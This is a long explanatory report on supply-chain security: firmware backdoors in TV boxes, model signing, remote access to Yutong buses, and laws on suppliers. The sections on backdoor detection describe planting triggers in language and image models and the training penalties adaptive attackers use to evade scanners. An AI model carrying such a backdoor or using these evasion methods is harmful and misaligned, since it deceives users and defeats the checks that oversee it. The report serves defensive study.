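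Comparing builds would not have exposed a backdoor in a ready-made static library. Such a library is already machine code, so the laboratory would have copied the same compromised file into its own build and got the same hash as the maker. To find the backdoor this way, the laboratory would also have needed the library's source code. That is often a problem with Android devices, because chip companies keep much of their code secret. A laboratory could receive the code under a confidentiality agreement, but the public would then have to trust the laboratory.

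There may be an easier way to find a backdoor like Keenadu. The source code of Android's core is public, so a laboratory can build its own libandroid_runtime.so and look for functions in the maker's copy that aren't in the public code. Some of the findings would be false alarms, because makers also change Android for legitimate reasons and different build tools produce somewhat different files, but a reviewer would know where to look.

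A reproducible build wouldn't prove that Videostrong was honest either. If the company had published source code that contained the backdoor, every laboratory that rebuilt it would have reproduced the backdoor. Rebuilding would help by guaranteeing that a reviewer was reading the code on the boxes. The reviewer would then have to recognise that a program that installed apps on command from a server was malicious, even though DoFun's legitimate updater did the same. The affiliates' programs wouldn't be in the source code, because the boxes downloaded them later.

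### Keeping a public log of released firmware

A firmware transparency log is a public list of hashes, one for each firmware version a maker releases. The maker can add entries, but nobody can remove them without being noticed. Before a device installs an update, it checks that the log includes the update's hash. Google announced such a log for its Pixel phones in 2023.

The log server arranges the entries in a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root, so people who saved earlier roots can detect the change. The server can also prove that one version is among a million entries by supplying about 20 hashes, because a tree of that size has about 20 levels. Independent observers need to compare the roots they receive, because the server could otherwise show different lists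 to different people.

A log makes it hard to secretly send special firmware to a few victims. It would also stop a maker from giving customers a different version from the one the laboratory tested, provided that the laboratory published the hash of its version. But if XCPE's firmware was the same in both places and misbehaved only in customers' homes, a log wouldn't have stopped it, because the firmware's hash would have been in the log and every box would have accepted it.

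The infected tablet firmware would also have passed, because logging firmware doesn't involve checking whether it is safe. But a log would have helped with the investigation afterwards. If the brands had also kept the files available, researchers could have checked every version since 2023 and told owners when the backdoor first appeared on their model.

To guard against the programs that XCPE downloaded later, the boxes would have had to refuse any app that wasn't in a log. The maker writes the software that enforces this rule, so a malicious maker can leave an exception for itself. An outside laboratory would have to check the firmware for such exceptions.

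### Separating the box from the rest of the home

An owner who doesn't trust a TV box can put it on a separate network, such as the guest network that many routers offer. This would hide the owner's computers and cameras from XCPE, which could map the network around a box.

The Kimwolf botnet infected millions of TV boxes by exploiting a flaw in residential proxy services that let attackers reach other devices on the same home network. After Synthient published its research on Kimwolf in January 2026, dozens of proxy companies fixed their systems and the botnet broke into smaller pieces, according to Krebs.

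Separation doesn't stop the proxy. A streaming box needs the internet, so strangers' traffic can use the same connection as the owner's films. If a proxy customer uses that connection to guess passwords on a website, the attack appears to come from the owner's IP address.

A gateway that learns normal traffic would have particular trouble with such a box. The malware starts soon after the owner first switches the box on, so the gateway may learn the proxy traffic as normal. Sharing a model between homes wouldn't correct this if most boxes of that type had the same firmware. A list of permitted destinations would work better, as long as someone other than the maker wrote it.

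### Shutting down the servers

Google used legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled XCPE and more than a dozen malware families it delivered. The takedown covered more than a million owners without requiring them to do anything, and most of them probably never knew they had a problem. No other defence described here could have done that for boxes already in people's homes.

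But the backdoor is still in the firmware. Arntz warns that other criminals could exploit it, and the operators may have used the programs they sent out from August to prepare for losing their servers. Google expects people who run backdoors or buy access to them to change tools quickly. The takedown came 19 months after the one against BADBOX 2.0, and three months after the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service whose software Google also found on the XCPE boxes. HUMAN Security, which took part in the XCPE operation, argues that such actions still help because they make the business less profitable.

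To keep Videostrong from starting again, Google also banned it and any future subsidiaries from building certified Android devices or supplying software to other certified makers. The ban is a company's decision about its own certificate, unlike the laws some governments use to exclude suppliers. It doesn't stop Videostrong from selling boxes with the open-source version of Android, as the makers of the BADBOX 2.0 devices did.

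## Tracing training data, signing models and testing them for backdoors

Just as a build record shows which source code went into a TV box's firmware, a training data record shows which data went into a learned model. *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed using such records to find poisoned data before a model goes into service.

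In one example, a regulator puts gas sensors around factories and trains a model to learn which emissions make the city's air worse. A factory manager who wants lenient rules can release a harmful chemical next to the sensors on days when the city's air is likely to be clean. The model then fails to link the chemical with bad air. The manager can reach the sensors at one factory but not at the others, so the poisoned readings should come from only a few sources.

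The method, which the researchers developed at IBM, sorts the readings into groups by origin, such as the sensor or the factory. For each group, it trains one model with that group's data and one without, then compares their accuracy on data that somebody has checked. If leaving the group out raises accuracy by more than a set threshold, the method drops it. To set the threshold, the researchers added groups of untampered data in 20 trials and measured how much the accuracy changed.

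In simulations with ten honest devices and two dishonest ones, the filter needed at least 100 trusted data points before it beat having no defence. With 380, the model was almost as accurate as one trained on honest data alone. In another simulation, with 300 trusted points, the filter still helped when seven of ten devices were sending poisoned data.

Makers with no trusted data can also use a version of the method that tests the models on the devices' own readings, except those from the suspected group. This version helped only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. The exact limit means little, because the test used about 120 training examples of two handwritten digits.

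Two compromised devices can also help each other avoid detection. In one simulation, device A's false readings shifted the model's decision boundary, and device B supplied readings that fitted the shifted boundary. The model scored 89% with A's data and 78% without it, so A's data appeared legitimate. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking all the devices whenever the filter catches one. With 1,000 sensors, that could raise the number of comparisons from a thousand to about a million.

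### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose a maker collects training pictures for its doorbell detector from several groups of camera sensors. The detector is 92% accurate on trusted pictures when its training includes the first group's pictures and 95% accurate when it doesn't, so the software drops that group.

A second group supplies good pictures plus a few hundred in which a person with a checked umbrella is labeled "nobody". The trusted pictures, like the ones the engineers held back from training, contain no checked umbrellas, so the accuracy is 95% with or without this group. The group's pictures therefore stay in the training data, and the detector has a backdoor.

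Adding one umbrella picture to 1,000 trusted pictures would hardly help, since one mistake lowers the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If an honest group can change the accuracy by half a point, the trusted set would need at least six umbrella pictures before the second group stood out, and the maker would have to know the trigger already to include them. The second group's good pictures may even improve the detector slightly, which makes the software more likely to keep them.

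Baracaldo and colleagues tested only attacks that make a model less accurate, so their result with seven dishonest devices is no evidence about backdoors. Records of origin are still useful after somebody discovers a trigger, because the maker can look up who supplied the umbrella pictures, remove everything from that source and retrain the model.

### A genuine sensor can record a false scene

Filtering by origin works only if a device can't pass off its data as another's. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest building a physical unclonable function into each sensor and using it to sign the sensor's readings. The function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing differences, which make it extremely hard to copy.

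The signature proves which sensor produced a reading, but not that the reading fairly represents the surroundings. The factory manager never touches the sensor, which correctly measures the gas released beside it and signs the result. Similarly, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a printed face.

A second sensor further from the factory would make the deception harder, because the manager would have to fool both. Dang and colleagues also warn of stolen devices and of attackers resending old readings. A signed counter would expose the repeated readings, but a stolen sensor can keep producing valid signatures.

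### Signing datasets, training runs and models

A maker can extend the record beyond the sensor by storing a hash of each version of a dataset, then signing a statement that lists the dataset, the starting model, the training program, the settings and the finished weights. An investigator could later tell exactly which pictures trained a given model, provided that the maker kept them and told the truth. A poisoned dataset also has a valid hash, so the hash doesn't show whether the data is clean.

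In practice, signing has progressed furthest for finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format. The publisher lists every file in a model package with its hash, then signs the list. The format works with a company's existing keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a free signing service that ties a signature to an online identity.

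Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA's instructions show how to download and check a model for dashboard cameras. A successful check shows a camera maker that the files came from NVIDIA and are unchanged, but not which videos were used to train the model. Maruseac and colleagues still hope to add details such as training-data sources, and Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future goal.

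The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats signed files as the first of three levels. The second links a model to the models and other parts it was built from, and the third adds structured statements that software can check against a buyer's rules.

Even the first level is often incomplete. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that format a user's request for a language model. Many publishers sign the weights but not the templates, so an attacker can change how a model behaves without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package would prevent this, but the paper reports that publishers on open model-sharing sites rarely do it.

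### The file that the device actually runs

The model file that the original publisher signed is often too large for a small device. Quantization shrinks it by storing each weight in fewer bits. A language model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. A third party often does the quantization. This changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches.

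To rule out a backdoor added during the conversion, a buyer has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get exactly the same file. The third party's own signature on the new file wouldn't be enough.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the conversion could be repeated for 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on the sharing site Hugging Face. No publisher had recorded the full software environment, which affects how the computer rounds numbers and is needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and other data were available for 148 of the collections.

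This problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that disclosed more than most. They couldn't reproduce any of them from the published information alone, but after they worked out two missing settings, seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. But repeating the conversion can't help if the original weights already contain the backdoor.

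### Bills of materials and hardware attestation

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and software. CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for such lists. Like a good list of firmware components, a good AI bill of materials would help a maker respond quickly to a problem, in this case by finding every model trained on a poisoned image dataset.

The lists are only as reliable as the people who write them. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, points out that both formats document a model's history without cryptographic verification. A supplier can leave out an embarrassing dataset, and signing the list would show who issued it but not whether it was complete. Sharif proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to each answer the model gives, but this is one person's proposal, not a standard. Current practice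 falls far short of it. Only 19 of the 198 model descriptions that Liu and Tsai read stated the version of the conversion program.

Hardware attestation requires less trust in the supplier. Protected hardware, such as the kind Google uses for its phone keyboard, can sign a statement of which program it ran and on which inputs. A similar check could show that a camera is running the approved model.

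The model can be harmful even if the statement is true. If the inputs included the mislabelled umbrellas, the hardware would confirm that the approved program had trained the model on those pictures. The buyer also has to trust the company that made the processor.

### Searching for a trigger by trial and error

A buyer who receives a model without a reliable history has to examine the model itself. Running it on many inputs and looking for odd behaviour exposes a backdoor only if the buyer guesses the trigger.

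*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model that names the right capital of Peru even if the user suggests the wrong one. When the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user's mistake. The trigger consists of four pieces of text from the model's list of 49,152. There are about 5.8 billion billion sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years.

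For language models, the search is easier than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger can often set off a backdoor, and for some models a single piece is enough. But the tester must still notice that the answer is wrong, which is harder when it is slightly biased than when it is gibberish.

### Calculating what the trigger must be

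Trigger reconstruction replaces guessing with calculation. For a model that sorts pictures, the software searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same answer, y*, for every picture. It minimises

L(f(x with patch), y*) + λ × size of patch

where L again measures how far the model's answer is from y*, and λ sets how strongly the software prefers small patches. In a clean doorbell detector, getting the answer "nobody" for every picture would normally require a patch big enough to hide the person. In the detector with the backdoor, a small checked patch is enough. The software repeats the search for each possible answer and raises an alarm if one of them needs an unusually small patch.

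Neural Cleanse, an early scanner, searches this way for a trigger for each possible answer. It would need more than eight days for a model with 250 possible answers, according to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's comparison of scanners, Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on 13.8% of 210 clean models. The paper reports that it detected 45.3% of 1,200 models with backdoors, but this figure must be a mistake, because its detection rate was above 50% on each of the four picture collections in the test, and those four results combine to about 58%.

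Microsoft's scanner reconstructs backdoor triggers in language models. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When given only the formatting marks that normally surround a conversation, they often produce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and tests which phrases change the model's behaviour most. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the request and make its answer unusually predictable.

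The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor and that nobody has tried it on models that also process pictures, which would include the robot models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed phrase, and found only weak signs of memorisation in it.

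### Examining weights and internal activity

Yu and colleagues' own scanner, DFBScanner, doesn't run the model at all. The last layer of an image classifier has a set of weights wᵢ and a number bᵢ for each possible answer i. It computes a score for each answer,

scoreᵢ = wᵢ · features + bᵢ

and the highest score wins. A backdoor has to make one answer win whenever the trigger appears, whatever else is in the picture. Training often achieves this by giving that answer unusual weights or an unusually large b. The scanner compares the answers on up to 62 such measures and looks for one that stands out.

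Khilar applies a similar idea to language models. The scanner subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model and calculates which pieces of text the changes affect most. Every round of fine-tuning strongly affects certain pieces, so the scanner also needs several clean models for comparison. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, its top candidate was "ledger".

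Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors in a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through it while it processes text. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, so the two differ most on requests near the trigger. One test model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of requests by how much the two models differed, and groups related to the trigger came near the top. The ranking scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.18.

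The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers made sure some requests were close to the triggers. The method is also hard to compare with scanners that raise an alarm, because a person must read the top of the list and reach the verdict.

### Detection rates and attackers who know the scanner

The table below shows how three of these scanners performed against ordinary attackers and against adaptive attackers, who know how the scanner works and design the backdoor to evade it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft's scanner.

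| Scanner | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms | Found against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Language models with up to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | No figure in the announcement |
| Yu and colleagues | Image classifiers | 97.2% of 4,320 | 4.2% of 382 | 57–65% or 2.5–12%, depending on the attack |
| Khilar | Two small language models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 and 0 of 16 in the two strongest attacks |

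Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Yu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, but they measured it on only 210 clean models.

Even a 4.2% false positive rate is high if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models on a sharing site have a backdoor. The scanner would find about 97 of them but also flag some 4,200 clean models, so only about one alarm in 44 would be real. The scanner would still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

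The results against adaptive attackers are much worse. One attack on Yu and colleagues' scanner adds a training penalty that keeps the last-layer weights for all the answers similar. In the other, the attacker takes the last layer from a clean model and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers only. The scanner then found 11.7% of the backdoors in one picture collection and 2.5% in another. Evading the scanner this way lowers the attack success rate by eight or nine percentage points and ordinary accuracy by two or three, which many attackers would probably accept.

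Khilar's attacker adds the scanner's formula to the training error, so training suppresses what the scanner measures. The backdoor still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger was still the top candidate in at least one layer of each of the eight models, so a better way of combining the layers' results might recover it, but Khilar hasn't built one.

Trying to evade other scanners can weaken the backdoor or make it easier to discover. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers for a model that links pictures with text. When an attacker made the backdoor respond to the exact trigger but not to close approximations, the attack success rate fell by 30–40%, and the scanner still detected the backdoor reliably. *CSO-LLM* (2026) failed to detect the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in a model that judges whether a text is positive. However, other positive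 words also set off the backdoor, typically in 42% of cases, which makes an accidental discovery more likely. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who tried to make the suspect model's internal activity look normal also weakened the backdoor.

According to Khilar, such results suggest that attackers lose little when they only restrict which weights change, but more when they have to restrict how the model behaves. A buyer would therefore do better to combine a quick check of the weights with a method that runs the model.

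Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the weights can find. The proofs don't cover an attacker who only poisons training data, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors planted through training data should remain discoverable. If that is right, whoever trained the model poses a greater risk to a buyer than someone who supplied a few of its training pictures.

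### What an alarm means

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a programme on model backdoors in 2020. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Checking a model's weights was faster but worked much less well on large models. A method developed for pictures also needed a lot of work before it could handle text.

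According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models because there are too many possible inputs. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later. The scanner's results suggest this judgement is too broad for models with up to 14 billion weights, but they do not refute it for much larger ones.

Reese and colleagues also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a deliberate backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that a supplier was dishonest, though the buyer has reason to worry either way. The report describes completely removing a trigger without damaging the model as an unsolved problem, so rejecting a suspect model is safer than repairing it.

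### Obstacles on small devices

Even a small device can have enough computing power to check a model for backdoors. DFBScanner takes about five milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, so a camera could check a new image classifier before using it. The other methods need far more computing power. Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model, and Khilar's scanner needs the original base model and at least six clean versions of it. A maker would have to run these methods on a larger computer before release, preferably testing the quantized file that the devices will use.

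Models are also harder to check when their history is missing. A camera brand may get its detector from a contract manufacturer, which got it from a chip company that had adapted a free model from the internet. If nobody recorded which model the chip company started with, the brand can't compute the difference between that model's weights and the detector's. The original training pictures may no longer exist either.

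Some suppliers also refuse to hand over the weights. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model that is available only through a company's server. A large brand can make access to the weights a condition of its order. A household that buys one doorbell camera usually can't extract the weights from the firmware, so it can only watch what the camera does.

Monitoring a model while it is in use could catch a trigger that earlier tests missed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that methods based on a model's internal activity detect simple triggers in language models well but complex ones less well. Such monitoring takes memory and power that a battery-powered sensor may not have. Dang and colleagues suggest light filtering on or near the device and heavier checks at the gateway and on the server.

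When a device retrains its own weights at home, the factory's signature and test results apply only to the version it shipped with. The maker could keep that version in the device's memory and restore it when something goes wrong, but the owner would then lose everything the device had properly learned since.

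## Buses their maker can reach remotely, and laws on suppliers and updates

A bus operator can afford more testing than a household with one doorbell camera, but neither can read the software it receives. In the summer of 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding region, examined how much access the makers of its electric buses had kept to the vehicles. Its experts took two buses into a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

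### What Ruter found

Yutong could reach each of its buses through the mobile network, using a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The connection led to the system that controls the battery and power supply, and Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they couldn't send pictures.

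This is evidence only that Yutong could interfere. Ruter doesn't report that anyone stopped the bus remotely during the test, or that Yutong had ever done so to a bus in service. Remote driving seems impossible. The Danish transport company Movia infers this from the cameras being offline, in a fact note included in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025).

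Later accounts made the finding sound stronger. Fortune (2025) carried a news agency report that the test of the buses "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". An EU risk assessment, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), refers to "an undisclosed functionality" for stopping the vehicle. Ruter itself did not call the access undisclosed and said it was for updates and diagnostics.

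The test also can't show that Chinese makers keep more access than European ones, because the two buses differed in age as well as origin. Sustainable Bus' *Cybersecurity in connected buses* notes that new European models, including one from Mercedes, are starting to offer remote updates too.

Ruter's experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong. The provider has since fixed them. Such flaws could let an intruder misuse a maker's access without the maker knowing.

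### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote control of its buses technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company also said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the systems that control the vehicle.

Part of this answers a charge that Ruter didn't make, that someone could steer the buses from China. A bus may still stop if its power supply shuts down. The two companies also disagree about which systems the connection reaches, since Ruter traced it to the battery and power controls.

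The promise about approval also depends on whether the bus enforces it. If the bus rejects any update the operator hasn't approved, the operator has real control, but if Yutong's staff simply ask first, the operator has to trust them. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that the maker controls the update process, which is encrypted and closed to outside inspection. Tjomsland belongs to the project behind the Norwegian tests. Sending a test bus a correctly signed update without the operator's approval could show whether the bus rejects it, but this would need Yutong's help.

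### What operators and governments did next

Ruter began building firewalls to keep control of the connection in Norway, and announced stricter security requirements for future purchases. It kept using Chinese buses, and in August 2026, 305 of its 1,401 buses were from China and Oslo had another 76 on order, according to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

The Norwegian transport ministry proposed two measures that month in its *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). New guidance would advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries Norway cooperates with on security, and to use several makers. The other measure would let counties depart from the zero-emission rule for new city buses if security required it. Neither measure is a ban, and the consultation ran until 19 November. The ministry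 stresses that a Chinese diesel bus would be no safer than an electric one, because the weakness lies in the software and connections of modern buses in general.

Movia has more at stake, because most of its electric buses are Chinese. News reports such as Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports* gave the number as 469, but Movia's own table lists 420 from Chinese makers. The difference is the 49 buses from Ebusco, which Movia counts as European. Ebusco has its head office in the Netherlands, but its buses are assembled in China, mostly from Chinese parts.

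The consultancy EY then reviewed the buses' security for Movia. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that the review, which Movia released in September 2026, gave Movia no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and didn't test a bus. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reports that Movia still plans to tighten security and wants clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting.

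Singapore ordered 100 buses from a group that includes Yutong. Its transport ministry said in January 2026 that independent experts were checking manufacturers' assurances that the electric buses already in service couldn't receive remote commands. Several Swedish transport companies effectively exclude Chinese buses, but because of forced labour rather than remote access. They require independent factory audits, which are probably impossible to carry out in China.

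### The argument for excluding a supplier

Governments that exclude a supplier usually argue that the supplier can change the device after the sale, that another government can force it to do so, and that the buyer couldn't detect the change in time.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled vehicles stolen during the war in Ukraine, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. Ford, Volvo, Nissan and BMW also offer services that can immobilise a stolen car. But the premise applies to nearly every maker of modern vehicles, so it is not a reason to exclude a particular one.

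It also applies to makers of parts. The Danish civil security agency warned Movia that a weakness in one shared component could allow an attack on a whole fleet, wherever the component was made. Buses from European brands can contain Chinese parts. Solberg (2026), in *Avviser at europeiske busser er sterkt avhengige av kinesiske komponenter*, reports that Volvo's Norwegian bus company says its buses have little Chinese content, but that this excludes the batteries. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) replies that there is more opportunity for harm when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country outside Norway's security partnerships. This seems right for updates, since the company at the end of the chain normally signs them.

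The second premise depends on law and politics. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the Danish agency names it as a factor to consider when judging a supplier. But the Chinese government may have good reasons not to make a company stop its buses abroad. Yutong earned 21.11 billion yuan from bus products abroad in 2025 and 15.40 billion at home, so about 58% of the total came from abroad. Stopping buses in one country would put much of that foreign business at risk. The Norwegian ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack China's own vehicle brands, and the Danish agency knew of no case in which anyone had remotely disabled an electric bus.

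The prospect of losing sales is a weaker deterrent to an attack in wartime. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the existing requirements for buses date from a time when officials assumed everyone put economic interests first. A crisis would also make the buses more valuable as targets, because Norway would need them to evacuate civilians and move troops. Movia's contracts can last up to 14 years, and the current ones could run until 2041. A buyer therefore has to consider what relations with the supplier's government may be like long after the purchase.

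The main evidence for the third premise is a gap in vehicle regulation. UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to have a system for managing software updates, with measures such as signatures and version control, but the maker verifies what an update contains. The NIS Cooperation Group concludes that the current rules don't adequately deal with deliberately malicious updates. Yutong scored 100% for documented compliance on updates in EY's review, but a dishonest maker with good paperwork could get the same score. Google's findings about Videostrong's TV boxes show that a maker can also get a backdoor past tests.

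Attacks could become harder to detect as buses acquire driver-assistance systems. The same EU assessment considers a scenario in which a hostile state interferes with the training of such a system so that it misreads the road in a particular situation or after a particular command. Nobody has recorded an attack on the AI in a vehicle, but the experts consulted thought such an attack was plausible and would be hard to prove.

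Ruter's findings are the best objection to the third premise. Its Yutong bus has only one connection between the outside world and its critical functions, and the systems on board are not closely linked. Ruter therefore expects to be able to delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reach the bus. Whether this works depends on how much Ruter can learn from encrypted files. A harmful command might also come through the diagnostic connection without any new software, so there would be no update to examine.

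### Exclusion, firewalls, delays and manual override

Even if all three premises are true, exclusion makes sense only if it works better than other defences at a reasonable cost. Movia estimates that choosing European buses would add 2.2% to 4.5% to what it pays its operators. It paid them 3.4 billion kroner in 2024, so the extra cost across the whole network would be about 75 to 153 million kroner a year. EconoTimes gives 13 to 26 million for future tenders, which matches Movia's percentages if those tenders are worth a little under 600 million kroner a year. Another drawback is that European makers have often delivered late.

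Purchasing rules can also fail to exclude a company that controls a bus's updates remotely. A 2024 EU regulation lets public buyers favour buses by origin, defined as the place where the last substantial work on the bus was done. A Chinese company that finishes its buses in the EU would qualify, even though it might still control their updates from China. The rule affects only new purchases, so older buses stay on the road with the same connection.

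Buying from several makers may reduce the chance of losing all their buses at once, but only if the makers are independent. The Norwegian road authority expects buses from countries outside Norway's security partnerships to make up about 60% of the fleet by 2033 if nothing changes. Suppose one maker supplied all of these buses, and there was a 2% chance that somebody would use its access to stop them. If three makers supplied 20% each, with the same independent risk for each maker, the chance of losing some buses would rise to 5.9%, but the chance of losing all 60% at once would fall to 0.0008%. If one government could compel all three makers to stop their buses, that chance could be close to 2% again. This is a good reason for the ministry to recommend several countries as well as several makers.

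With local control of updates, the operator decides what reaches the bus. Ruter's firewall is an example, and this approach works for buses already in service, wherever they come from. Some people in the Norwegian debate suggested a simpler measure, pulling out the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland write that Ruter never demonstrated this in its tests, though researchers planned to examine it in autumn 2026. A firewall protects only the connections that the operator knows about. Besides a SIM card, a bus can have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a satellite link, and a tiny built-in chip can do the job of a SIM card without anyone noticing.

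With delayed installation, the operator waits before accepting an update, or tries it on a few buses first. If the operator tests the new software on ten buses for two weeks and all ten stop, the rest of the fleet is unaffected. The trial would not catch malicious code that waits for a later date or a command. Delays also hold up urgent patches, so they suit new features better than fixes for flaws that attackers are already using.

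A manual override would let a driver or mechanic keep the bus running after a harmful command. On an electric bus, it can't simply bypass the battery's control system, because that system also prevents overheating and fires. A safer override would disconnect the bus from the network and restart it with an older copy of the software stored at the depot. That copy would have to be free of tampering, and the override would have to work without the software it was replacing. Ruter's account doesn't include a test of such an override.

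For today's buses, these local measures look more useful than exclusion because they also guard against intruders and cover the buses already bought. They would work less well on a future bus whose steering, brakes and cameras all depended on the maker's online services. Ruter likens the current buses to a car from 2016 and wants requirements in place before buses become more integrated. Local measures also don't help if a supplier refuses to deliver spare parts, which is partly why the Norwegian ministry wants more variety among suppliers whatever its technical studies find.

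Operators can only use any of this if they know what to ask for. In November 2025, Norwegian bus companies objected that NSM's warnings about Chinese buses were too vague to turn into specifications (transport.no, 2025).

### The US rule on connected vehicles

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department banned certain car technology from companies with links to China or Russia. The ban covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software for automated driving. It applies to software from model year 2027, which is already on sale, and to hardware from model year 2030. Both importers and car makers must comply. From model year 2027, makers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there.

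The rule targets control over technology, so it applies even before a bad update occurs. It is directed at malicious suppliers and does little against an outsider who fools a sensor, a participant who poisons shared training, or an intruder who breaks into a trusted American company.

Under an exception to the rule, software that existed before 17 March 2026 may stay in new cars if no company with the prohibited links maintains or changes it after that date. A car maker can therefore keep old Chinese code but has to find someone else to maintain it. That removes the supplier's access, but the new maintainer may not know the code well. The rule covers only passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not have applied to Ruter's buses.

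### When a ban also blocks security patches

The US restricts foreign-made drones and routers through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise most devices with a radio before anyone can sell them in the country. The FCC keeps a list of equipment the government considers an unacceptable security risk, and new models on the list can't get authorisation. It added foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, with some exemptions. Owners may keep using models the FCC had already authorised, and shops may keep selling them.

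FCC rules restrict changes to listed equipment after authorisation, and new firmware can count as such a change. A strict reading would have stopped makers from patching millions of those older routers, so the FCC issued waivers allowing updates that protect users. Its first waiver for routers was set to run until at least 1 March 2027, and the agency can extend it.

The waiver keeps the devices patched, but it also lets suppliers considered a risk under the restriction keep sending updates. A malicious supplier could hide a backdoor in a genuine repair. Ending the waiver would block all updates, including patches, from suppliers that obey the law, but a supplier willing to plant a backdoor might ignore the ban.

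A government could reduce this conflict by paying to replace the most sensitive devices and allowing updates until then. It could also have an independent laboratory examine each update, though this would be slow and would face the same problems as testing a TV box. Continuing to patch an ordinary home router is probably less risky than stopping, but that may not be true of a router at a military base.

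### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for most connected devices, whatever country they come from. It mainly binds manufacturers, with some duties for importers and distributors. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and fuller information within 72 hours. This reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The remaining requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

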